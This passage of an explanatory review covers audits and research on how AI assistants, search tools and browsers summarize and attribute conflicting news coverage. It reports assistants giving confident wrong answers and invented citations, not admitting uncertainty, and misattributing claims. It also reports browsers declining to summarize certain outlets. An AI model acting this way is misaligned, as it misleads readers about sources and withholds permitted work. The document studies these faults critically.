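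AutoJourn can then expand the merged summary into a full news article, flag sentences that seem biased and suggest neutral replacements. The best version of the replacement step reduced the detector's estimated probability of bias by 91.5 percent. In one sample, it changed a phrase about "contentious dynamics" between the United States and China to "dynamics", which made the sentence more neutral but removed the information that there was a dispute.

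### When the aims conflict

Each method treats a view held by only one outlet differently, and the same is true of loaded words such as "riot".

| Method | A view that only one outlet holds | Loaded words | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied selection | More likely to appear, perhaps without the outlet's name | No specific rule | News |
| Belief merging | Usually drops out | Become positive or negative scores | Film reviews |
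| Event map | Counts as a possible sign of slant | Mostly removed | News |
| News-editor prompt | Appears with attribution | Attributed if they express a judgement | News and other texts |
| AutoJourn | Gets equal space if it represents one of two sides | Replaced with neutral words | Forum discussions |

Suppose a summary reads, "Outlet A calls the force excessive, and outlet D calls the protest a riot." It would do well on a test of whether summaries cover the outlets' judgements of the event. It would probably do worse on Lei and Huang's measure of emotional language, which counts words like "riot" regardless of who used them. Removing both judgements would improve the emotional language score but lower the coverage score. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which wording counts as neutral.

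Repetition causes a similar conflict. If nine outlets blame the protesters and one blames the police, varied selection treats the nine claims as largely redundant, so readers may see two accounts without learning that most outlets gave the same one. Belief merging would report only the majority's account. Neither approach is always right, because the nine outlets may or may not share a source. Including a phrase like "nine outlets, all citing the police" would give readers what they need to judge, but the system would have to track where each claim came from.

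For most news, the news-editor prompt seems the best starting point. It needs no training and no extra software, and its instructions match what a summary of a live dispute should do. Combining it with varied selection might work better still, as long as each key point keeps the names of its outlet and whoever made the claim. The researchers tested the methods on different material with different measures, so readers can't use the scores to tell which method works best.

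AutoJourn is the only one of the five systems with a public demonstration, which Ghosh and colleagues offer for research and evaluation. None of the papers reports that a commercial news or search product uses its method. People took part mostly as raters. Crowd workers checked GPT-4o's judgements about whether summaries answered the DiverseSumm questions correctly, two students rated the neutral summaries, and paid raters compared model summaries with human ones. No one tested whether readers of the summaries could say afterwards who had claimed what.

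## Audits of assistants' news answers by journalists and fact-checkers

Journalists who audit AI assistants type a question into the product and judge the answer, whereas researchers who test summarizing methods choose the articles in advance. A bad answer in an audit may therefore come from any step between the search and the citations. The audit shows what users get, but seldom which step failed.

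### The BBC's first test

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about current news. They rated the answers from "no issues" to "significant issues" on seven criteria, including accuracy, impartiality and context, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In February 2025, the BBC reported significant issues in 51 percent of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19 percent contained factual errors such as wrong numbers or dates, according to Tech.co's *Study*.

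The BBC had judged answers in one language, and many of those answers drew on its own reporting. Other newsrooms might have found fewer problems because assistants handled their websites better or because their journalists were less strict.

### Twenty-two broadcasters repeat the test

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC on a much larger version, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of the same four assistants in 14 languages. They all asked 30 core questions based on real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to extra questions that some broadcasters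 added. The organizers hid the assistants' names from the journalists.

The journalists judged whether the facts and direct quotations were accurate, and whether the cited pages supported the claims. They also judged whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context, including relevant viewpoints. They looked for editorialization, meaning words of judgement that the cited source didn't contain. An issue was "significant" if it had a material effect, for example if an inaccuracy could mislead the reader.

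The table gives the percentage of core answers with a significant issue. Each broadcaster rated about 120 core answers, except Finland's Yle, which rated one set in Finnish and another in Swedish.

| Issue | All answers | Lowest and highest assistant | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45 | 30 (Perplexity), 76 (Gemini) | 26, 67 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 15 (Copilot, Perplexity), 72 (Gemini) | 14, 51 |
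| Accuracy | 20 | 18, 22 | 8, 40 |
| Context | 14 | 10 (ChatGPT, Perplexity), 23 (Copilot) | 4, 24 |
| Opinion given as fact | 6 | 6, 8 | 1, 17 |
| Editorialization | 6 | 3 (Copilot), 11 (Gemini) | 2, 15 |

The editorialization rate covers only the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's material. When smaller issues are included, 81 percent of all core answers had some fault.

Gemini considerably raised the overall rate of significant issues, which was about 34 percent for the other three assistants combined. Its main problem was sourcing, and 42 percent of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54 percent, it made a wrong or unverifiable sourcing claim, usually by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers. Excluding quotations, Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, in 14 percent of its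 answers compared with 20 percent of ChatGPT's.

An answer with no links can be correct in every sentence, so the 45 percent figure doesn't measure how often assistants get the news wrong, although the title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), suggests that it does. A better measure of distortion is that, of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's material, 15 percent misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy, such as an inaccurate quotation.

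Accuracy varied much more between broadcasters than between assistants. Error rates ran from 8 to 40 percent across broadcasters. Chance can't explain the whole spread, because if every broadcaster had faced the same true error rate of 20 percent, samples of 120 answers would mostly have given rates between 13 and 27 percent. Assistants may do worse in some languages, and they were more likely to include links when answering in English. Journalists may also have applied the scale differently, which the EBU considers likely to explain some of the variation. The EBU also warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

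### Questions that caused the most trouble

The EBU also ranked the core questions by the share of answers that had a significant issue other than sourcing. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had the highest share, at 48 percent, followed by the question about the Myanmar death toll, at 47 percent. The questions about why the United States bombed Yemen and how Trump calculated his tariffs were both at 46 percent, and the question about Orbán was at 40 percent. The questions about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup and Elon Musk's origins ranked near the bottom, at 9 and 14 percent respectively.

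Assistants struggled most with stories that changed quickly, involved several actors or required the answer to say who had claimed what. News reports tend to conflict on such stories. One exception was the question "Why does Trump want to buy Greenland?", which concerns a politician's motives but led to problems in only 16 percent of answers. These results are only indirect evidence that assistants struggle with conflicting coverage, because the EBU did not check whether the sources for each question disagreed.

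### Cases in which sources differed

The EBU's examples are more informative than its percentages about how assistants handle conflicting sources. Many of the examples appear in its companion document, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts the faults into 38 kinds.

Czech Radio asked Copilot what China exports. The assistant cited an article based on a radio debate between two people with opposing views, but reported only one of the views. The Toolkit classifies this as "omitting significant/material viewpoint or opinion". Copilot did not need another search to find the omitted view, since both were in the article. Brevity may be part of the cause. Sweden's SVT noted that Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four assistants, and suggested that this was why they so often lacked context.

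When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated the tariffs, Copilot replied that they matched those of America's trading partners and accounted for subsidies, taxes and regulations. The journalist who rated the answer noted that this was the White House's explanation and that several economists had refuted it. The Toolkit calls this fault a "failure to adequately signpost opinion". Adding "the White House says" would have corrected the attribution, but it would not have told readers that economists disagreed.

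When SVT asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity's answer included the claims that a country can't join during a war and that possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion. It didn't make clear that these positions came from opposing sides of the conflict. This is close to merging, because readers get one explanation assembled from two rival ones. The EBU groups this answer with the Czech case, although Copilot left out a viewpoint there and Perplexity included both without attributing them.

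Assistants also attributed opinions to broadcasters that had only reported them. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT", believed Orbán had undermined democratic institutions. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of how climate change affects wildfire risk, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. In the protest example, a summary would make the same mistake if it described outlet C as blaming the police when C had reported that each side blames the other. Readers comparing coverage would then mistake a neutral outlet for a partisan one.

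#### Reports from different dates

Yle's journalists observed that assistants often combine articles published at different times, which can produce a misleading story. For example, when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

Perplexity made a less obvious error about the Myanmar earthquake. Soon after the earthquake, the United States Geological Survey published a forecast from a computer model, which some assistants mentioned alongside reported deaths. Perplexity described the forecast's range of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths as officially unconfirmed, which made it look like a competing death count and created a conflict that the sources didn't contain. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE suggested saying instead that the model gave a 35 percent probability of a toll in that range.

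#### A missing denominator

When Belgium's VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those.

The answer calls all 219 events "analyzed" and omits that only 29 were. It therefore implies that climate change made about 11 percent of the analyzed events worse, whereas the source gives 25 of 29, or 86 percent. A checker looking for the numbers 219 and 25 would find both on the cited page. The EBU classes the error as an omitted detail, but it also distorts the finding. If another outlet had reported the 86 percent correctly, a reader might have concluded that the two sources disagreed.

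#### One trade war, two targets

Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT, and VRT asked Perplexity, whether Trump was starting a trade war. Both assistants said yes, but ChatGPT said it was mainly against Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity said it was mainly against the European Union. The EBU takes this as a sign that assistants adapt the facts to the user, and the Toolkit lists it as "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording".

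The comparison can't show why the answers differed, because the assistant, the language and the requested broadcaster all varied. The Toolkit calls its examples of this fault suggestive. Both answers may have been faithful to their sources, since Belgian newsrooms had good reason to focus on tariffs against Europe. In that case the selection happened during the search, and neither reader would have known that the answer depended on whose news it came from. A test of whether the broadcaster affects the answer would put the same question to one assistant in one language, changing only the broadcaster's name.

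#### Silence and repeated reports

The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge", Musk had not made one. The Toolkit classifies this as a failure of logic. Such a mistake is particularly misleading in a summary of news coverage because it presents an outlet that did not report a claim as having denied it.

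Belgium's RTBF found that assistants presented articles from news agencies such as AFP as RTBF's own reporting. Several outlets can publish the same agency article, so a summary that names each outlet may seem to have several independent sources when it has only one, as with outlets A and B and the hospital's figure.

### What the categories don't count

The EBU published rates for its broad criteria but not for the 38 kinds of fault in the Toolkit. None of the criteria is specific to flattened or merged sources. The next table shows where a journalist might record faults in summaries of the invented protest.

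| Summary | Fault | Possible EBU criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Several people were injured when police and protesters clashed." | Flattening | Context |
| "Police said 11 were injured." | Merging | Accuracy or sourcing |
| "Three people were injured after protesters threw bottles at police." | One-sided selection | Context |
| "Outlet D reports a clash in which protesters threw bottles." | D's judgement, "riot", is gone | Context, or none |

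The context category also covers missing background, such as how bird flu spreads, so the 14 percent rate doesn't measure how often assistants left out one side of a dispute. This method probably misses flattening more often than any other fault, because a journalist can spot a false number by opening the cited page but has to know the rest of the coverage to notice a missing disagreement.

Editorialization, similarly, covers only judgements that an assistant adds. For example, Perplexity wrote that Trump had used a "politically motivated formula" for the tariffs, although neither of the two ZDF articles it cited described the formula that way. ChatGPT called the methods "simplistic, even flawed" and attributed this to RTBF, which had used neither word. The criterion does not count cases where an assistant deletes a source's judgement, so the 6 percent rate does not measure how often assistants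 change a source's frame.

The broadcasters' comments suggest that assistants merged sources often enough for journalists to notice. SVT's evaluator complained that Gemini had mixed facts, opinions and analysis from several sources into a "mishmash" that an average reader would struggle to untangle. GPB listed "fabricated or assumed consensus" among the faults that the assistants' polished style concealed. Neither broadcaster said how often it saw these faults.

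### Prompts, judges and comparisons

Almost every prompt began with a request for the broadcaster's own material, as in "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" This helped the broadcasters see how assistants treat their work, but it makes the study a weak test of how assistants combine reports from outlets that disagree, because an assistant that gave only NPR's account would have followed its instructions. The assistants also drew on other publishers, and the journalists did not mark them down for it.

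The wording may also have increased Gemini's sourcing errors. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the request by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. For example, it introduced most of one answer to NPR as "drawing from NPR sources", but none of the 11 sources it listed were NPR's. People who don't name an outlet in their questions might see this less often.

All 22 participants were public service broadcasters, which value impartiality. Assistants that followed the request therefore had few chances to combine a left-leaning report with a right-leaning one, as the laboratory tests with AllSides articles required. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their websites but removed the blocks while collecting the answers, so on an ordinary day an assistant might have to rely on other pages.

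Each broadcaster judged how assistants had treated its own journalism. A newsroom knows its own articles, so it can notice small changes. For example, RTVE found that ChatGPT had said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". RTVE called this "a very relevant nuance", though an outsider might well consider it trivial.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the results. They are asking for more control over how AI companies use their articles, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. A BBC survey published alongside the study suggested that audiences partly blame the news outlet for an assistant's errors, so a broadcaster may judge an error more harshly when it is the one misquoted. Hiding the assistants' names kept reviewers from favoring any of the four products, but they could still have been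 strict with all of them. The EBU quotes examples, so readers can decide for themselves how serious each one is.

The EBU does not report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating. It trained the journalists with videos, definitions and examples, and each broadcaster's project team then checked every issue rated significant. This check was better suited to removing false alarms than to finding faults the journalist had missed. If several broadcasters had rated the same English answers, the results would have shown how much of the range from 26 to 67 percent came from differences between the journalists.

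The journalists also didn't rate any answers written by people. A journalist with 100 words to explain why the United States bombed Yemen would leave something out too, and another journalist might rate the omission as significant. Human summaries in the DiverseSumm tests fell short of a perfect faithfulness score. The EBU's rates therefore show that assistants often fell short of journalists' standards, but not how much worse they were than a person doing the same job.

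### Changes between the two rounds

The BBC took part in both rounds, so the EBU could compare 362 answers from the first with 237 BBC answers from the second. The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant issue.

| Issue | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 31 | 25 |
| Context | 22 | 13 |
| Opinion given as fact | 12 | 3 |

The drop from 51 to 37 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller change in accuracy could be. Gemini improved most, with accuracy problems falling from 46 to 25 percent of answers and context problems from 36 to 5 percent. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, which is less surprising because it ran on GPT-4o both times.

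The questions also changed. They had to be chosen further in advance to coordinate 22 broadcasters, so fewer concerned developing stories, which are hard for assistants. This would have made the second round easier, but the BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones, which may have made it harder.

The share of questions that assistants refused to answer also fell, from 3 percent in the first round to 0.5 percent (17 of 3,113) in the full second round. This makes assistants more useful, but refusing to answer is different from admitting that nobody knows. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know".

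The percentages describe 2025 models that companies have since replaced. The free version of ChatGPT, for example, had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its report in October 2025. The kinds of fault are still a useful checklist for testing new products. The EBU said in its press release that it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Naming the source of an excerpt

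A March 2025 study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, tested how well eight AI search tools cite news articles. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran 1,600 queries, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

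The tools seldom indicated that they couldn't find the article, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. The paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones, so the BBC's switch to free versions may not have put the tools at a disadvantage. Some tools invented web addresses or cited copies of an article on other websites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

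The task is harder in one respect than ordinary answering, because the tools in this test had to find the source of an excerpt, while an assistant that writes from pages it has just fetched already has that information. The results are therefore better evidence about searching than about whether an assistant can credit two rival accounts to the right outlets. Links to copies matter more for conflicting coverage, because a copy can hide which newsroom did the reporting.

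### Asking the same question every day

The EBU collected one answer from each assistant to each question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been testing whether answers stay the same over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then rated repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

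Full Fact's five criteria are factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes communicating uncertainty, and civic responsibility includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. Both are relevant when sources conflict, but neither separately measures whether an answer reports each side's claim.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic questions. But models sometimes presented outdated information as current, and they varied in how clearly they credited their sources. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. An audit that asks each question only once could make such a model look better or worse than it usually is.

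Several models also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This error would count as "inaccurate scope or generalization" under the EBU's Toolkit. Two government pages with different rules may both be right, so a good answer has to say where each rule applies, rather than give only one or present them as contradictory.

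Unlike the EBU study, Full Fact's report includes a benchmark answer for each question, so readers can see what the charity considers correct. The raters used these answers as a standard and did not score them as a human baseline.

The choice of model version may also affect the results. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in 2026, in which models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. In its account of the trial, Full Fact says it accessed the models through the companies' services for software developers and can't tell which versions people use in the apps. It also reports that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims after Full Fact contacted Google. The EBU avoided this problem by testing the free products directly.

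### False claims and election news

Correcting a known falsehood is a different task from reporting a live dispute. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU study excluded Google's AI Overviews because they often didn't appear for its core questions, so its rates may not apply to them.

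When one account is a known falsehood, an assistant should reject it and use the reliable one. If it treated the injury figures from the protest the same way, it would report either the police count or the hospital count and omit the other. A good result on propaganda therefore doesn't show how well an assistant handles disagreement between honest sources.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran a larger audit. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that experts judged 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, healthcare and other subjects. The answers came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error.

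Most of the failed election answers therefore contained no factual error, and failed because of a political lean or the sources they cited. Like the EBU's 45 percent, the headline figure combines very different kinds of faults. A political lean could mean a one-sided selection of accurate facts, which would be directly relevant to conflicting coverage, or just a single loaded word.

### How companies responded

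The EBU's report includes no replies from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity. In The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson responded to Forum AI's audit by saying that the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Publishing the rated answers would let companies and outside researchers check disputed ratings.

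After the BBC complained, Apple temporarily switched off its notification summaries for news apps. Anyone could see that the summary about Luigi Mangione was wrong by comparing it with the original headline. Faults in longer answers take more work to prove. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, and many were checking answers against their own organization's reporting.

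## Automated audits of chatbots and browser summaries

Checking answers by hand is slow, and in 2026 two research teams had software do most of the checking. One scored 12,600 chatbot answers against BBC articles, and the other compared 41,331 browser summaries with the articles they came from. To work at this scale, both teams had to decide in advance what would count as an error, and the rules they chose work less well when outlets disagree.

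### Same-day questions in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues ran their test from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the chatbots tested, then wrote 25 questions per service. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a name or a quotation, and had five options, one of them correct. The wrong options included near-miss numbers and statements credited to the wrong person. All six chatbots could search the web.

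The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
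| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, although all wrote it fluently. When they answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The gap is also partly due to BBC Hindi running more local stories, which the chatbots got wrong more often in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages up the search results.

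Multiple choice also made the task easier. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the five options. Accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with the options to about 70 or 71 percent without them, depending on which of three AI models judged the free answers. The drop ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22 for GPT-4o mini. The judges marked replies such as "I could not find..." as wrong, so declining to answer scored no better than answering incorrectly. The team did not have time to test people on the questions, so the study can't compare the chatbots with a careful reader using a search engine.

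### Answers from a different source

Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. All three agreed on only 54.5 percent of them, so the shares are approximate.

| Cause | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant enough | 38.8 |
| Answered from a source with different details | 32.7 |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2 |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2 |
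| Credited a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 4.5 |
| Misread the right source | 3.3 |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8 |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5 |

Suzgun and colleagues call the second cause "source divergence". The chatbot finds a page on the right subject and answers from it, but the page's figure or quotation differs from the one in the BBC article. One question was what share of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent, while English-language shipping reports give 10 to 12 percent. GPT-5 answered 10 percent, citing an Indian shipping website, and the researchers scored the answer as wrong.

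GPT-5's answer was faithful to the page it cited. It may also have been accurate, since the two figures could cover different years or different groups of mariners, and the researchers didn't investigate which was better. The study measures accuracy as agreement with one BBC article, which the chatbot may never have seen. Two members of the team report in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) that 28.5 percent of Grok 4's answers cited the BBC, compared with 6.9 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and between 0 and 0.2 percent for the other three. They think these differences reflect which companies respect the BBC's ban on automated copying at least as much as how well each one searches.

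The 490 cases of source divergence, 3.9 percent of all answers, are the part of the audit closest to conflicting news coverage, because each involves two sources that differ on a detail. But the multiple-choice format doesn't allow the best reply, which would give both figures and their sources.

In some of the published answers, chatbots notice a disagreement between sources but resolve it badly. When asked about the budget of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*, Claude said it had found conflicting information and listed four reports. Two gave less than C$5 million per episode, one gave about "$3.6 million", and Wikipedia gave just under C$3 million. Claude chose C$3.6 million as the most specific figure. The BBC article had given the budget as less than C$5 million and converted that to US$3.6 million, so the third report was probably repeating the same figure in US dollars.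 Claude treated two matching reports as conflicting and chose an amount that no source had given in Canadian dollars.

In another case, the BBC's figure is doubtful. Its article said 125 million viewers had watched Bad Bunny perform at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro found reports of 135 million for the half-time show and 124.9 million for the whole game, and a lower half-time figure of 128.2 million from the ratings company Nielsen. It chose 135 million, which the researchers counted as an error. If the other reports are right, the BBC had given the audience for the game, so the option marked correct was also wrong.

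Timing probably explains a third disagreement. BBC Arabic reported that floods had forced around 180,000 people to evacuate a Moroccan city. GPT-5 found two outlets that reported 50,000, which looks like an earlier count. The chatbot wrote 50,000 in its explanation but, because that figure wasn't among the options, selected 10,000, which neither outlet had reported.

A company can also instruct its chatbot to look for disagreement. Grok's published instructions include "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". Suzgun and colleagues quote this instruction but do not attribute Grok's results to it, because the chatbots also differ in training, search index and ranking.

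### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news they ask about. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about American and Canadian news, such as who had said something, and added a sixth option for "insufficient information" or "none of the above". They asked each of four chatbots 100 of these questions. On ordinary questions from the same days, the chatbots scored between 88 and 96 percent.

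| Chatbot | Right answers with a false premise (%) | False premises noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 36 |

One question was what percentage of Project 2025's policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53 percent but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that matched the number and ignored the name would pick 53 percent. This is the same mistake as writing "Police said 11 were injured" in a summary of the invented protest, except that here the user prompts it by naming the wrong source.

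Flagging a faulty premise and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude usually flagged a mistake in the question but still picked a wrong option more than half the time, whereas Grok often answered correctly without mentioning the premise. Claude's failure is less harmful to readers than GPT-5's, because a warning that the question rests on a mistake is useful even when the answer is wrong.

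These questions were written to mislead, on four days and in English only, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues present them as a sign that the high scores are fragile. The tested models all came out in 2025, so their successors may do better.

### Checking browser summaries sentence by sentence

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested summarization without search in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. A script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet, and had each browser summarize it using its default method. All three browsers gave valid summaries of 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

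Xia and colleagues considered including Breitbart and ZeroHedge but dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarize them. Someone comparing outlets through these summaries would therefore miss those sites' accounts. Chrome sometimes returned what looked like a summary even when a human-verification test had blocked the article. The researchers discarded 628 Chrome responses from pages with such a test, compared with 7 each from Edge and Comet, so Chrome's published accuracy leaves out some of its least reliable answers.

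GPT-5.5 checked the summaries in two steps. It first rewrote each summary as a list of self-contained sentences, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It then compared each sentence with the article and labeled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A sentence counted as supported only if the article backed every fact in it. If outlet A's report on the protest said that police charged the crowd but didn't mention rain, "Police charged the crowd in heavy rain" would be unverifiable.

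| Browser | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Unverifiable (%) | Summaries with every sentence supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 25.3 |
| Comet | 83.4 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 42.1 |
| Chrome | 76.6 | 3.3 | 20.1 | 12.1 |
| Average | 82.8 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

The software's labels matched human labels on 94 percent of 880 test sentences. Two people independently labeled 269 of those sentences and agreed on 87 percent before discussing their differences, so some of the boundaries between labels are debatable. The outlet's political leaning made almost no difference to accuracy.

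One of the researchers also read the 880 sentences, which came from 90 summaries, and sorted the 163 faulty ones by type.

| Type of fault | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim credited to the wrong person or group | 11 | 40 | 51 |
| Claim stronger than the article's | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Taken from elsewhere on the page | 0 | 19 | 19 |
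| True background that the browser added | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Made-up claim | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Xia and colleagues regard most of these faults as minor, and many are. In the last row of the table, the summary gave the correct title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former American health official, where the article had given the title of a chapter. The audit had to label the summary "contradicted", even though it was more accurate than its source, because the measure tests only faithfulness.

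The most common fault was crediting a claim to the wrong person or group, which matters more for disputed news than the researchers' overall verdict suggests. It occurred in about one sentence in 17, usually because the summary had combined several speakers. For example, one article quoted a rights advocate who expected around 200 immigration agents to begin raids in Chicago before dawn, while local officials had said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed the advocate's details to "rights advocates and local officials", which made one activist's claim appear to have official backing. That summary covered a single article. Summaries of several articles involve more speakers, so they give a model more chances to make the same mistake.

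Like any check that only asks whether each sentence has support, this one can't catch omissions.

### Shifts towards neutral wording

Xia and colleagues also labeled the politics and emotional tone of each article and summary, mostly with GPT-5.2. The table gives averages for the three browsers.

| Trait | Articles with it that got a milder summary (%) | Articles without it whose summary gained it (%) |
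|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | 30.8 | 2.6 |
| Stance for or against a party | 33.0 | 1.6 |
| Negativity | 34.8 | 8.8 |
| Anger | 56.1 | 2.3 |
| Fear | 21.2 | 11.7 |

The summaries were milder than their articles more often than they were harsher, but the summaries of about seven in ten slanted articles kept the slant. The browsers also differed a lot. The software labeled 60.8 percent of the articles ideologically neutral, compared with 74.8 percent of Edge's summaries, 67.9 percent of Chrome's and 62.7 percent of Comet's, so Comet's net effect was only about two percentage points.

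Fear rose more often than the other traits, usually because a summary stated a threat bluntly and dropped the hedges. In one case, the summaries kept every fact and changed only the order. The article opened by saying that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started, while the summaries began with the alarming part, the outbreak.

The shift was uneven between the parties. The next table gives the percentage of articles whose summary took a more neutral stance.

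| Article's stance | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | 37 | 38 | 30 | 34.9 |
| Against Democrats | 37 | 33 | 30 | 33.3 |
| For Republicans | 53 | 40 | 31 | 41.2 |
| Against Republicans | 24 | 24 | 20 | 22.6 |

To find out why, the researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They concluded that praise usually lies in emphasis and choice of quotations, which summaries easily lose, whereas criticism is often the substance of the article. This would explain why summaries softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. The researchers also noticed that articles critical of Republicans tended to focus entirely on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats often appeared as a side theme in articles that praised Republicans. Among the articles against Democrats, 27 percent were also for Republicans, compared with 14 percent of the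 articles against Republicans that were also for Democrats.

This explanation is reasonable for most of the gap, though it rests on only 20 articles. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it fits Edge less well. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary" but sometimes as a neutral one. It used the neutral label for 6.6 percent of articles favorable to Republicans and 1.9 percent of those favorable to Democrats. In summarizing the same article, Comet wrote that it "argues" that blaming Trump was misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether" Trump was responsible. A reader who asked Edge to summarize two articles with opposite answers to that question might learn only that both discuss it.

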